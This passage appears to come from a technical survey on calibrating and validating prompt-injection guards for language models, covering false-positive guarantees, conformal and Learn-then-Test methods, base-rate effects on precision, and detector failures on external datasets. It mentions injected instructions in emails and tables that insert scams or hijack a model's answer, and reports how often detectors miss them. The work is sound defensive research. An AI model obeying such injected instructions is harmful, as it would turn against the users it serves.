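The problem remains with a looser limit. *Beyond AUROC* estimates a threshold for a 5% FPR from 200 harmless prompts and acknowledges that the actual rate will deviate somewhat by chance. If the threshold flags ten of the 200 prompts, the true FPR has a 95% range of 2.8% to 9.0%. To guarantee an FPR of at most 5%, the threshold could flag only four of them.

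### The smallest samples and the price in recall

The strictest threshold that the data can supply is just above the highest harmless score. Its true FPR exceeds α with probability (1 − α)^n. For a guarantee, this must be no more than δ, the accepted chance of failure, so the developer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 harmless inputs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many inputs, but higher confidence takes relatively few extra. Going from 95% to 99% confidence in a 1% limit raises the minimum from 299 to 459.

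The minimum sample gives a valid threshold but usually an unnecessarily high one. Take a detector with normally distributed scores that would catch 70% of attacks if the developer knew exactly where its FPR was 1%. With a sample instead, the strictness of the guarantee costs recall:

| Harmless inputs | Most the threshold may flag | Average true FPR | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 49% |
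| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.65% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 68% |

In the running example, w = 0.5 and t = 0.60 flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs and caught 75% of attacks. If the developer had fixed that setting beforehand, the 95% upper limit on its true FPR would be 1.7%. The uniform bound, which covers every threshold at once, gave 5.7%. To bring the 1.7% limit down to 1%, the guard can flag at most four of the harmless inputs, so the threshold must be higher than 0.60. At 0.70, the guard flags two and catches 60% of attacks, so meeting the 1% limit lowers recall by at most 15 percentage points.

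### Ties, and guarantees that hold only on average

Language models asked for a probability tend to return a few round numbers, which breaks the assumption of continuous scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, scored emails with two such models and with BERT, a smaller language model that they trained for the task. They compared a threshold chosen on validation data with one chosen by conformal prediction, a method based on ranks, using 2,000 separate legitimate emails. The target FPR was 1%, and these are the test results:

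| Model | Distinct scores | FPR, validation threshold | Recall, validation threshold | FPR, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Tied scores are a likely cause of Claude's 4.0% false positive rate. Sampling error can't explain it, because the validation split had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true rate of 4% would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of flagging 1% or fewer of them. If the quantile lands on a score that many emails share and the rule flags everything at or above it, the whole group gets flagged. Flagging only scores strictly above the one at the chosen rank keeps the guarantee valid, but it may force the threshold up to the next round number, which is probably why GPT-4o lost so much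 recall.

Finer scores recover some of this loss. Bista and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers. Averaging three runs instead of using one increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Recall at the conformal threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the FPR still near 0.5%. Adding a second detector's score should also break many ties. Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw.

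The conformal guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. It gives a new input the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags the input if p(x) is at most α. This keeps the FPR within α on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, but not for 95% of them. With 2,000 harmless inputs and a limit of 1%, the rule flags anything above the 20th-highest score. For continuous scores the true FPR then averages 1.0%, with a 47% chance of exceeding it. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs the 13th-highest score instead. The average guarantee has a smaller minimum sample, 99 harmless inputs instead of 299, for the same reason.

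### The umbrella algorithm

The rank calculation takes the score as given. Tong and colleagues built a complete procedure around it, which they call an umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score. It belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which puts a limit on one type of error and then tries to minimise the other. For a guard with a limit on false alarms, it runs as follows:

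1. Choose the limit α and the accepted chance of failure δ.
2. Split the harmless inputs at random into two halves.
3. Train the score on the first half and all the attacks. With finished detectors, this means choosing the weights.
4. Score the n inputs in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
5. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), for j from k to n.
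6. Take the smallest k with v(k) ≤ δ, and flag new inputs that score above the k-th score.

Here v(k) is the probability that at least k of the n scores fall below the population's cut-off for an FPR of α, which would make the k-th smallest score too low a threshold. It's the same binomial sum as before, counted from the other end.

The running example uses 500 of its 1,000 harmless inputs to choose the weights and the other 500 to set the threshold. For α = 1%, v(500) is 0.7%, v(499) is 4.0% and v(498) is 12.3%, so the algorithm takes the 499th score as the threshold and flags one of the 500. The last three steps don't use the attacks, so all 200 can be used to choose the weights.

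Tong and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the random split and combines the resulting classifiers by voting. In simulations it still met the limit and missed fewer positives, but their proof covers only a single split. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the umbrella algorithm to data arranged in multidimensional arrays.

The same calculation can limit missed attacks if the developer sorts attack scores instead. With 200 attacks and a limit of 5%, the guard may miss at most four. A threshold low enough to meet this limit may not be high enough to meet the limit on false alarms.

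### Testing many settings at once

The umbrella algorithm spends half of the harmless inputs on choosing weights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to search weights and thresholds together on one dataset and keep a guarantee. They treat each setting as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the data.
2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its true FPR is above α.
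3. Compute a p-value, which here is the probability that a guard with a true FPR of exactly α would flag as few harmless inputs as this one did.
4. Certify the settings with small enough p-values, using a correction for the number of tests.
5. Choose any certified setting, for example the one with the highest recall.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets the limit. The developer can therefore choose among them using the same data without weakening the FPR guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover recall, so the chosen setting's measured recall is still biased upward.

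The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. For the 1,111 settings in the running example, each p-value must be below 0.05/1,111, or 0.000045. A setting passes only if it flags none of the 1,000 harmless inputs, which gives a p-value of 0.99^1,000 = 0.000043, just below the limit. With fewer than 996 harmless inputs, no setting could pass, even one with no false alarms.

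Fixed-sequence testing wastes less of the data. The developer orders the settings beforehand, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The order doesn't affect the guarantee, but a bad order may stop the search early. For fixed weights, the natural order is from the highest threshold to the lowest, since the FPR never falls as the threshold drops. With 11 weights, the developer can run one sequence per weight, each at level δ/11.

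This is how many false alarms each method allows for a 1% limit with 95% confidence:

| Method | Harmless inputs for the test | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed in advance, all the data for the threshold | 1,000 | 4 |
| Umbrella algorithm, half the data for the weights | 500 | 1 |
| One sequence for each of 11 weights | 1,000 | 2 |
| Bonferroni over 1,111 settings | 1,000 | 0 |

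The umbrella algorithm and the 11 sequences both allow a measured FPR of 0.2%, so neither is clearly better here. With five detectors and 1,001 weight combinations, using one sequence per combination would again allow no false alarms, so holding out data to choose the weights would be better. Equal weights need no search and keep the full allowance of four false alarms.

Learn then Test can also limit two error rates at once. The developer computes a p-value for each rate and uses the larger one. When testing a single setting against limits of at most 1% FPR and at least 80% recall, the setting passes if the guard flags at most four of the 1,000 harmless inputs and misses at most 30 of the 200 attacks. If no setting passes, the procedure certifies nothing, and the developer needs more data, a better detector or a looser limit.

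Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a search over two thresholds, each with 1,001 possible values, on 8,000 images. One threshold controlled false alarms about unfamiliar images and the other controlled errors on the rest. Each time their method certified a setting, it passed that setting's error allowance to neighbouring settings. With δ at 10%, the chosen thresholds broke a limit in 10% of random data splits, so the method used almost all of its allowance even with about a million possible combinations.

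### Recent uses on language-model guards

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied Learn then Test to guards that have no threshold. Their guard is a general-purpose language model that answers "block" or "allow", so they selected its prompt instead. They generated 20 candidate prompts on training data, then used separate data to certify those with a missed-attack rate below a set limit (10%, 20% or 30%). From the certified prompts, they chose the one that blocked the fewest harmless inputs.

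No prompt passed in four of the 12 combinations of two models, two injection datasets and three limits on the missed-attack rate. Three of those four failures were among the four cases with the 10% limit. This is partly because the correction divides the accepted 10% overall chance of failure among the 20 prompts, leaving 0.5% for each. A prompt then needs at least 51 attacks without a miss to pass the 10% limit, compared with 22 for a single prompt chosen in advance. Where a prompt did pass, its missed-attack rate on test data stayed within the limit.

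Jawad and colleagues' second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results. This would normally invalidate the test, so the method limits what each check reveals about the data and keeps track of the checks. It found a certified prompt in all 12 cases, though sometimes a much less useful one. For one model and dataset at the 10% limit, it let through 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for the first method.

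In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) used fixed-sequence testing on a guard in which a probe that needs little compute decides when to consult a model that needs much more. They used 30% of their calibration data to discard poor thresholds and order the rest, then tested the remaining thresholds on the other 70%. A developer could order combinations of weights and thresholds the same way. In their main experiments, the guarantee covers the share of inputs sent to the model, but not missed attacks.

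*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction for a guard that checks text as a model writes it. Its proof assumes the tests are independent, but they aren't, because they share data. The guarantee still holds because the correction is also valid for dependent tests.

### Bounds on precision

A limit on the FPR does not limit the share of flags that are false. With a base rate b, a recall of at least R and an FPR of at most F, precision is at least

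bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

For R = 0.70 and F = 0.01, precision is 0.89 if 10% of inputs are attacks and 0.41 if 1% are. The developer has to know the base rate or assume a lower limit for it. The bounds on R and F must both hold at once, so each again needs 97.5% confidence.

If the validation split has the same base rate as real traffic, the developer can bound precision directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for classifiers that may decline to answer, by counting errors only among the answers given. A guard's flags correspond to those answers. At w = 0.5 and t = 0.60, 10 of the 160 flags were false, a precision of 0.94. If the developer fixed w and t in advance, the lower 95% confidence limit on precision is just under 0.90. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 at that confidence level takes at least 29 flags, and guaranteeing 0.99 takes at least 299, even if none of the flags are false.

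*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives this type of guarantee for a language model that grades answers and can abstain. The guarantee limits the error rate among the verdicts the model gives.

Searching for a threshold is harder when the limit is on precision, because precision can fall as the threshold rises. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions answered by several language models, explains that fixed-sequence testing starts with the few highest-scoring answers, so one error among them can end the search immediately, even if lower thresholds would pass. The study therefore uses a Bonferroni correction over 20 thresholds and two groups of questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers.

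Vemuri and Srebro (2020), in *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds*, prove a bound on precision that covers every threshold at once. For n inputs, k of them flagged, the margin is

(1/k)√(n ln(4n/δ)/2) + (n/(2k))√(π/(2(n − 1)))

For the 160 flags among 1,200 inputs, the margin is 65 points, which is almost useless. With 10,000 inputs and the same share flagged, the margin is still 24 points. It grows as the guard flags fewer inputs, so it is widest at the high thresholds where precision usually looks best.

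### Near-duplicates and other broken assumptions

Like the earlier bound on recall, these guarantees require the examples to be independent draws from the inputs the guard will receive, so near-duplicate prompts weaken them. Suppose the 1,000 harmless inputs are 200 originals with five versions each, and the versions of each original always score alike. The developer believes four false alarms are allowed, but they occur in groups of five, so the threshold ends up above every score. The chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% is then 0.99^200, or 13%, while the developer thinks it is below 5%. No threshold chosen from this data can support the 1% limit, because that takes at least 299 independent examples and there are only 200.

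If versions of the same prompt are similar but not identical, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between the guard's decisions on them. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, 1,000 prompts are worth about 333, enough for a 1% limit only if the guard flags none. The safest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen version of each prompt and count those.

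*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, sets a threshold that allows three alerts among 192 harmless replies, for a measured FPR below 2%. Even if the replies were independent, there would be a 46% chance that the true FPR is above 2%, and the 95% upper limit would be 4.0%. The study computes its test intervals by resampling 24 groups of replies, one for each request template. If the replies used to set the threshold are grouped the same way, and those in a group always score alike, the effective sample size is 24. Even a threshold that flags none of them would then have a 95% upper limit of 11.7% on its FPR.

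The guarantees can also fail when real traffic differs from the calibration data. For the average guarantee, Bista and colleagues show that the FPR can rise to at most α + ε if the two distributions of harmless inputs differ by ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An ε of 1% hardly matters when the limit is 5%, but when the limit is 0.1%, it could raise the FPR to 1.1%.

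Except in Learn then Test, the weights must also be final before the developer sees the threshold data. Suppose the developer sets a threshold for each of 11 weights on the same 1,000 harmless inputs, allowing four false alarms each time, and keeps the weight with the highest recall. Each weight alone has a 2.9% chance of a true FPR above 1%, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 32%. Choosing by recall makes the developer more likely to keep such a weight, because a threshold that is too low catches more attacks. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the whole scoring procedure before collecting fresh harmless examples, and repeating both steps after any change to the model or its prompt.

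## Why can a threshold that passes the test split fail on outside data?

A test split corrects for selection optimism, but it comes from the same source as the validation split and so shares its peculiarities. If every attack in a corpus uses capital letters and no harmless prompt does, a guard that flags capitals will pass the test split but fail on ordinary traffic.

Real corpora have less obvious peculiarities. In the main corpus of PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim used GPT-4o-mini to reword every harmless prompt but only about half of the attacks. A detector could gain accuracy by treating GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of harmlessness. Whether any detector did so is unknown, and scores on the validation and test splits could not show it, because both splits contain the same kind of reworded prompts.

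### What makes a set external

A dataset counts as external only if other people or another process produced and labelled it, and if it contains no near-duplicates of the training or validation data.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) check for near-duplicate prompts when evaluating their own detector in *Gate AI*. They break each prompt into all its sequences of five consecutive characters. For each pair of prompts, they calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct sequences found in both prompts divided by the number found in at least one. Two prompts with 100 distinct sequences each, 90 of them shared, have a similarity of 90/110, or 0.82. They treat pairs at about 0.8 or higher as near-duplicates and keep them in the same fold in one of their two cross-validation runs. A developer could use the same test to remove near-duplicates from an external set. The test misses paraphrases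 that share few sequences with the original, so the developer also needs to know where each prompt came from.

Developers also can't use an external set to make any choice about the guard, including how to rescale the scores, which detectors to include and which version to release. Suppose a developer finds too many false alarms on the external set and raises the threshold until the rate is acceptable. The set is now validation data, and its new FPR is subject to selection optimism. The developer could instead reset the threshold on half of the set and test on the other half. That gives a fair result for this source, but the second half is then an ordinary test split, so any claim about outside data needs another source.

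When Goehausen and Sousa compared their detector with competitors, they reset its threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's published FPR, then reported F1 on the same inputs. They call this "double-dipping" and say that it slightly overstates F1. Their main results use one threshold for all 16 datasets, but they describe its selection inconsistently. In one place they say they chose it on the predictions they report, and in another they say they used separate data. With a single threshold and 12,111 inputs, which of these they did probably makes little difference to the results.

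### A high F1 with a 31% false-positive rate

PIDS-Bench shows that a test split may reveal little about a threshold. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, each with five random seeds. Two are fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa-v3-FT and the smaller DistilBERT, and the third is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. For each run, they chose the threshold with the highest validation F1.

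They then applied these thresholds to 872 harmless prompts from three public corpora. The prompts discuss topics such as security, system prompts or how to instruct a model, but they don't try to attack one. The last three columns of the table below show averages over the five runs.

| Detector | Thresholds chosen | Test F1 | FPR on the 872 prompts | Lowest such FPR with test F1 of at least 0.95 |
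|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 0.010, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444, 0.904 | 0.988 | 32.8% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112, 0.252, 0.382, 0.610, 0.664 | 0.983 | 47.1% | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.518 in every run | 0.967 | 45.1% | 24.1% |

The thresholds for DeBERTa-v3-FT cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, yet its test F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.0008 between runs. The stuttering classifier showed the same pattern, but Shire and Kim also report how the scores are distributed. On a larger set that adds 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark, one run scored 62.8% of prompts at or below 0.1 and 32.1% at or above 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the FPR on that set by only about 5 points.

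At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa-v3-FT also had an average test F1 of 0.988. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the test split but 31.4% of the 872 outside prompts.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold on the grid, and none gave both a test F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the outside prompts, for any detector or seed. Among the thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest FPR on the outside prompts was between 15.0% and 31.1% for DeBERTa-v3-FT, depending on the seed, and between 12.3% and 38.8% for DistilBERT. The F1 requirement isn't especially strict, since a detector with no false alarms on the test split could miss 9.5% of attacks and still meet it. The search also used the labels of the outside prompts, which gave the detectors an advantage they wouldn't have in use.

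With a weaker F1 requirement, some thresholds do meet the FPR limit. DistilBERT can reach a 5% FPR on the larger harmless set, but its recall on the test split is then 78.9%. An operator who cares mainly about false alarms might accept that.

Recalibrating the scores didn't help. Shire and Kim used temperature scaling, which divides a detector's logits by a constant so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. This halved the calibration error of DeBERTa-v3-FT but left its FPR at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can change which threshold gives a particular pair of error rates, but it can't produce a better pair.

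Choosing a threshold on validation data can make outside performance worse. An off-the-shelf detector from ProtectAI had a test F1 of 0.904 at its default threshold of 0.5 and flagged 21.6% of the larger harmless set. Shire and Kim searched on validation data and found a threshold of 0.002, which raised test F1 to 0.929 but also raised the share of harmless prompts flagged to 32.2%.

Another of their experiments shows that the source of the external data matters. They added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data and retrained the detectors. DeBERTa-v3-FT's FPR then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public corpora. A developer who tested only on prompts written in the same style as the new training data would have concluded that retraining had fixed the false positives.

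However, not all of the 872 prompts are fully external. Two of the three corpora, OpenAssistant and Dolly, also supplied harmless prompts that GPT-4o-mini reworded for the training data. Shire and Kim found no text shared with the training data, but an exact-text search would miss the original of a reworded prompt. DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 4.7% of the Dolly prompts and 18.3% of the OpenAssistant prompts. It flagged 37.0% of the 664 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied no training prompts. The strictest external figure is therefore 37.0%, rather than the 31.4% for all 872 prompts. The corpora differ in other ways too, so the overlap may not be the reason for the lower rates on Dolly and OpenAssistant.

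### One frozen threshold in five conditions

PIDS-Bench mostly tests false alarms. Biswas measured both false alarms and missed attacks for ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The tests used frozen thresholds, which are fixed on one dataset and applied unchanged to others. The 399 harmless prompts used to set the 1% thresholds came from a dataset published by deepset.

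The panel has five conditions. One is the deepset data itself, and another is a dataset of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Two use emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark, with an injected instruction at the end of each attack document. Some of these instructions insert scams or misinformation. Others, called hijacks, change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in code or replace words with emoji. The last condition, NotInject, contains only harmless prompts with words common in injections.

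Biswas also tested a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Biswas prompted it to answer whether the input contains an injection, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" rather than "No" as the score. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the FPR.

| Condition | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset (source of the thresholds) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% | 31.2% / 1.0% |
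| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% | 8.1% / 8.8% |
| Documents with scams or misinformation | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% | 46.7% / 0.1% |
| Documents with hijacks | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 80.5% / 0.1% |
| NotInject (harmless only) | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% | – / 2.9% |

The FPRs on outside data range from 0.1% to 46.0%. Sampling error in the 399 prompts can explain a true rate of up to about 2.6%, so most of the increase comes from the change of data. An FPR guarantee based on those prompts would also have failed.

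Outside data isn't always harder. All four detectors missed fewer jailbreaks than deepset attacks, probably because jailbreaks are closer to what these detectors were trained on. The panel shows that error rates measured on one dataset are a poor guide to the rates on another. It doesn't show that good detectors became bad, because three of the four already missed more than half of the deepset attacks at a 1% FPR.

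### Misplaced thresholds and inseparable scores

The judge missed more hijacks than ProtectAI-v2 (80.5% versus 69.3%), but a different threshold could help the judge much more.

The judge has an AUC of 0.909 on these documents, so it usually gives an attack a higher score than a harmless document. Its threshold is in the wrong place, because scores for this kind of input are lower than for the deepset prompts. We can calculate how much a better threshold must help. If no threshold had a recall more than J above its FPR, the AUC could be at most

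1/2 + J − J²/2

An AUC of 0.909 means that some threshold has a recall at least 57 points above its FPR (J ≥ 0.57), but at the frozen threshold the difference is only 19 points.

Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which goes a little too far. An AUC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee high recall at an FPR of 1%, because the AUC could mostly reflect good recall at thresholds with more false alarms. If the operator can't accept that many false alarms, moving the threshold may not be enough.

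ProtectAI-v2 has an AUC of 0.424 on the same documents, which is worse than random ranking. At the frozen threshold, it flags 39.7% of the harmless documents and only 30.7% of the hijacks. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, and lowering it would do the reverse. With this AUC, no threshold with a 1% FPR could catch more than 0.424/0.99, or 43%, of the attacks. ProtectAI-v2 fell far short of that limit when Biswas reset the threshold using the harmless documents themselves, missing 98% to 99% of the attacks in the two document conditions. The lowest miss rate among the three detectors was 68%.

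A developer can tell the two failures apart by comparing the frozen threshold with an oracle threshold, which is chosen using the external labels to meet the same FPR limit. If the oracle threshold has good recall and the frozen one doesn't, the frozen threshold is misplaced. Collecting harmless inputs from the new source and resetting the threshold should help, though the developer then needs fresh data to test it. If even the oracle threshold has poor recall, the scores don't separate harmful from harmless inputs well enough at that limit, and the guard needs a better detector. The oracle result is only for diagnosis, since nobody could have chosen that threshold in advance.

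A weighted sum can have either problem. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.882 on the deepset data, so a search for weights on that data could reasonably give it some weight alongside the judge. On the hijack documents, that weight would tend to push the scores of harmless documents above those of attacks. Moving the threshold couldn't undo this, because the weights would be wrong for the new data.

One threshold may not suit every source, even if the scores separate attacks from benign text well within each one. Goehausen and Sousa check this by finding the threshold that gives the target false positive rate on each source and measuring how far it is from the shared threshold. If emails need a threshold of 0.9 and chat prompts need 0.3, a shared threshold of 0.9 misses attacks in chat, while 0.3 causes too many false alarms on email. The operator could set a separate threshold for each channel,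 provided an attacker can't choose which one applies.

### Holding out whole datasets

A developer who already has data from many sources can use each one in turn as the outside data. This is leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the detector, or choose the weights and threshold, on all the others.
3. Apply the result unchanged to the dataset set aside, and record the scores and errors.
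4. Repeat until every dataset has been set aside once.
5. Report the result for each dataset, along with any pooled figure.

Ordinary cross-validation instead divides every dataset among the folds, so the training data always includes examples from each source.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared ordinary cross-validation with holding out whole datasets, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets (17 after merging two similar ones). The detector, a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on test splits from the same sources, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. For three other language models, the drop from cross-validation was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

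Part of the reason may be that many datasets contain only one class. Six have only attacks and five have only harmless prompts, so a classifier can get their labels right just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's source from the same activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower in five datasets with a more even mixture of attacks and harmless prompts when the dataset was held out.

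For six datasets with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on the test split with accuracy when training excluded the whole dataset. The second measurement used a threshold of 0.5, and the two measurements used different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Test split from the same source | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
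| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Because the Enron emails are all harmless, these figures mean an FPR of 0.8% on the test split and 17.4% when the detector was trained without Enron emails. Performance on SafeGuard barely changed, so the drop on one dataset doesn't predict the drop on another.

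The best threshold also varied across Fomin's held-out datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. Compared with the best threshold for each dataset, the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than 1 on Jayavibhav and SafeGuard. The BIPIA figure needs care because 95% of that dataset's prompts are attacks. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.976, so a very low threshold looks good there regardless of the detector's scores. The detector also separates attacks from benign prompts poorly on BIPIA, with an AUC of 0.655.

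The pooled AUC of 0.912 mixes both kinds of failure. It compares scores across datasets, although a different classifier scored each held-out dataset. If one classifier's scores were all too high, the pooled AUC would fall even if that classifier ranked the prompts in its own dataset perfectly. AUCs for individual datasets avoid this problem, but they exist only for datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts. They range from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

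Holding out a dataset doesn't help much if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench, two separate collections of harmful requests, one at a time, the detector caught 71.1% of their prompts. It caught 44.6% when both were held out together. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless requests, were exact duplicates across datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves its duplicates in the others, so the held-out results may be slightly too good.

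Using held-out results to make choices biases those results too. For the three other language models, Fomin picked the activation layer with the highest held-out accuracy. The held-out AUCs for these models are therefore probably a little too high, and the true drops may be larger than reported.

If the detector scores are already stored, leave-one-dataset-out testing of the weights and thresholds only requires repeating the grid search once per dataset. But the detectors' own training data must also exclude the held-out dataset, which can be hard to check for an off-the-shelf product.

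The procedure tests a way of choosing settings, not one final setting. With 17 datasets, it produces 17 settings, and the developer normally releases another one chosen on all the data. Only a completely separate dataset can test that final setting directly.

### Unrepresentative or badly labelled external sets

A developer may object that a failure on an external set says more about the set than about the guard. The 872 prompts in PIDS-Bench all concern subjects that are likely to cause false alarms, so 31.4% isn't an estimate of the FPR on ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim make this point themselves. If a share q of harmless traffic resembles these prompts and the rest resembles the test split, the overall FPR for DeBERTa-v3-FT is

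1.24% × (1 − q) + 31.4% × q

This is 1.5% when q is 1%, and 7.3% when q is 20%. The result may hardly matter for a recipe assistant but may rule out the detector for a company that answers security questions. The external set measures the error rate on one kind of input, and the operator still has to find out how common that input is.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and their effect depends on the set. In a harmless set, an attack included by mistake counts as a false alarm when the guard correctly flags it. Shire and Kim had two people label a sample of 200 prompts from the larger harmless set. They disagreed about whether one prompt was harmless, and the first labeler marked three as not clearly harmless. Counting those three as errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 4.3%. Even at that limit, if all the errors were among the 872 outside prompts, they would make up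 about 7% of those prompts, far too few to explain an FPR of 31.4%.

Labels were a bigger problem for Biswas. On the full BIPIA set, attacks and harmless documents had about the same average score. Many of the supposed attacks were ordinary requests that a guard could reasonably pass, such as asking for a book recommendation. Biswas removed those categories before running the final panel. This was sensible, but it means the detectors' scores influenced the choice of external data.

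Some of the remaining labels are also open to dispute. Biswas gives a request to translate a response as an example of a harmless instruction, yet the hijack set still includes 30 translation attacks. Removing them wouldn't change the conclusion about the judge. Even if it missed all 30, it must have missed about three quarters of the other hijacks. (Running the injections against live models gives another check on the labels, and about two in five worked.)

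Datasets can also differ in what they label as an attack. ProtectAI's detector caught every password-extraction attempt in Fomin's benchmark and none of the plain requests for harmful information. The detector is meant to find injections, and a plain harmful request doesn't contain one. Counting these requests as misses tests the detector on a task it wasn't built for, although an operator who needs both kinds of protection should still know that it doesn't catch them. Goehausen and Sousa find some of these labeling differences by manually checking prompts that have conflicting labels across datasets.

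The best reply to these objections is to use several external sets and report each one separately. If one set has bad labels or unusual prompts, the others still provide evidence, and readers can give more weight to the sets that resemble their own traffic. An average would hide the differences between sets. In PIDS-Bench, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.889 across prompts from four specialised fields, but it caught only 43.5% of attacks about code, with an FPR of 2.9%. For legal prompts, it caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of harmless prompts, a rate that varied widely between seeds.

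A threshold can pass on several external sets and still fail elsewhere, although one failure on a well-labelled set is enough to show that it doesn't work everywhere. If the sets were a random sample of all the sources the guard will be used on, and the threshold passed on five out of five, the 95% upper limit on the share of sources where it fails would still be 45%. With 17 out of 17, the limit would be 16%. Public datasets aren't a random sample of sources, so the real uncertainty is greater.

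## How do these choices change reported precision, recall and attack success rate?

A guard can have a precision of 99% in a published evaluation and 8% in use, even if its recall and FPR are the same in both. This happens when attacks make up half of the test inputs but only a tiny share of real traffic.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a guard screens a million inputs, catching 90% of attacks and flagging 1% of harmless inputs. If half of the inputs are attacks, it flags 450,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless inputs, for a precision of 98.9%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, it flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless inputs, for a precision of 8.3%.

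| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision, FPR 1% | F1, FPR 1% | Precision, FPR 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.942 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.905 | 83.3% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.623 | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.151 | 4.3% |

A small error in the FPR also matters more when attacks are rare. If the true FPR is 2% instead of 1%, precision falls by about one percentage point on the balanced set but by almost half when one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. A threshold that flags four of 399 harmless prompts (about 1%), like those Biswas used, still has about a 10% chance of a true FPR above 2%.

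Real base rates are hard to find, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea for web pages in *BrowseSafe++*. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that either a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged. Three language models then checked about 1.09 million of these pages, and only 5.3% were judged to contain an injection. The share among all the pages the agent read was probably much lower. By design, exactly half of the pages in the benchmark's test split contain an injection.

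They also trained a text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and report its results at two thresholds. The table shows these results for pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. The recalls follow from the reported F1 and FPR, and the last two columns assume a million pages with 1,000 attacks.

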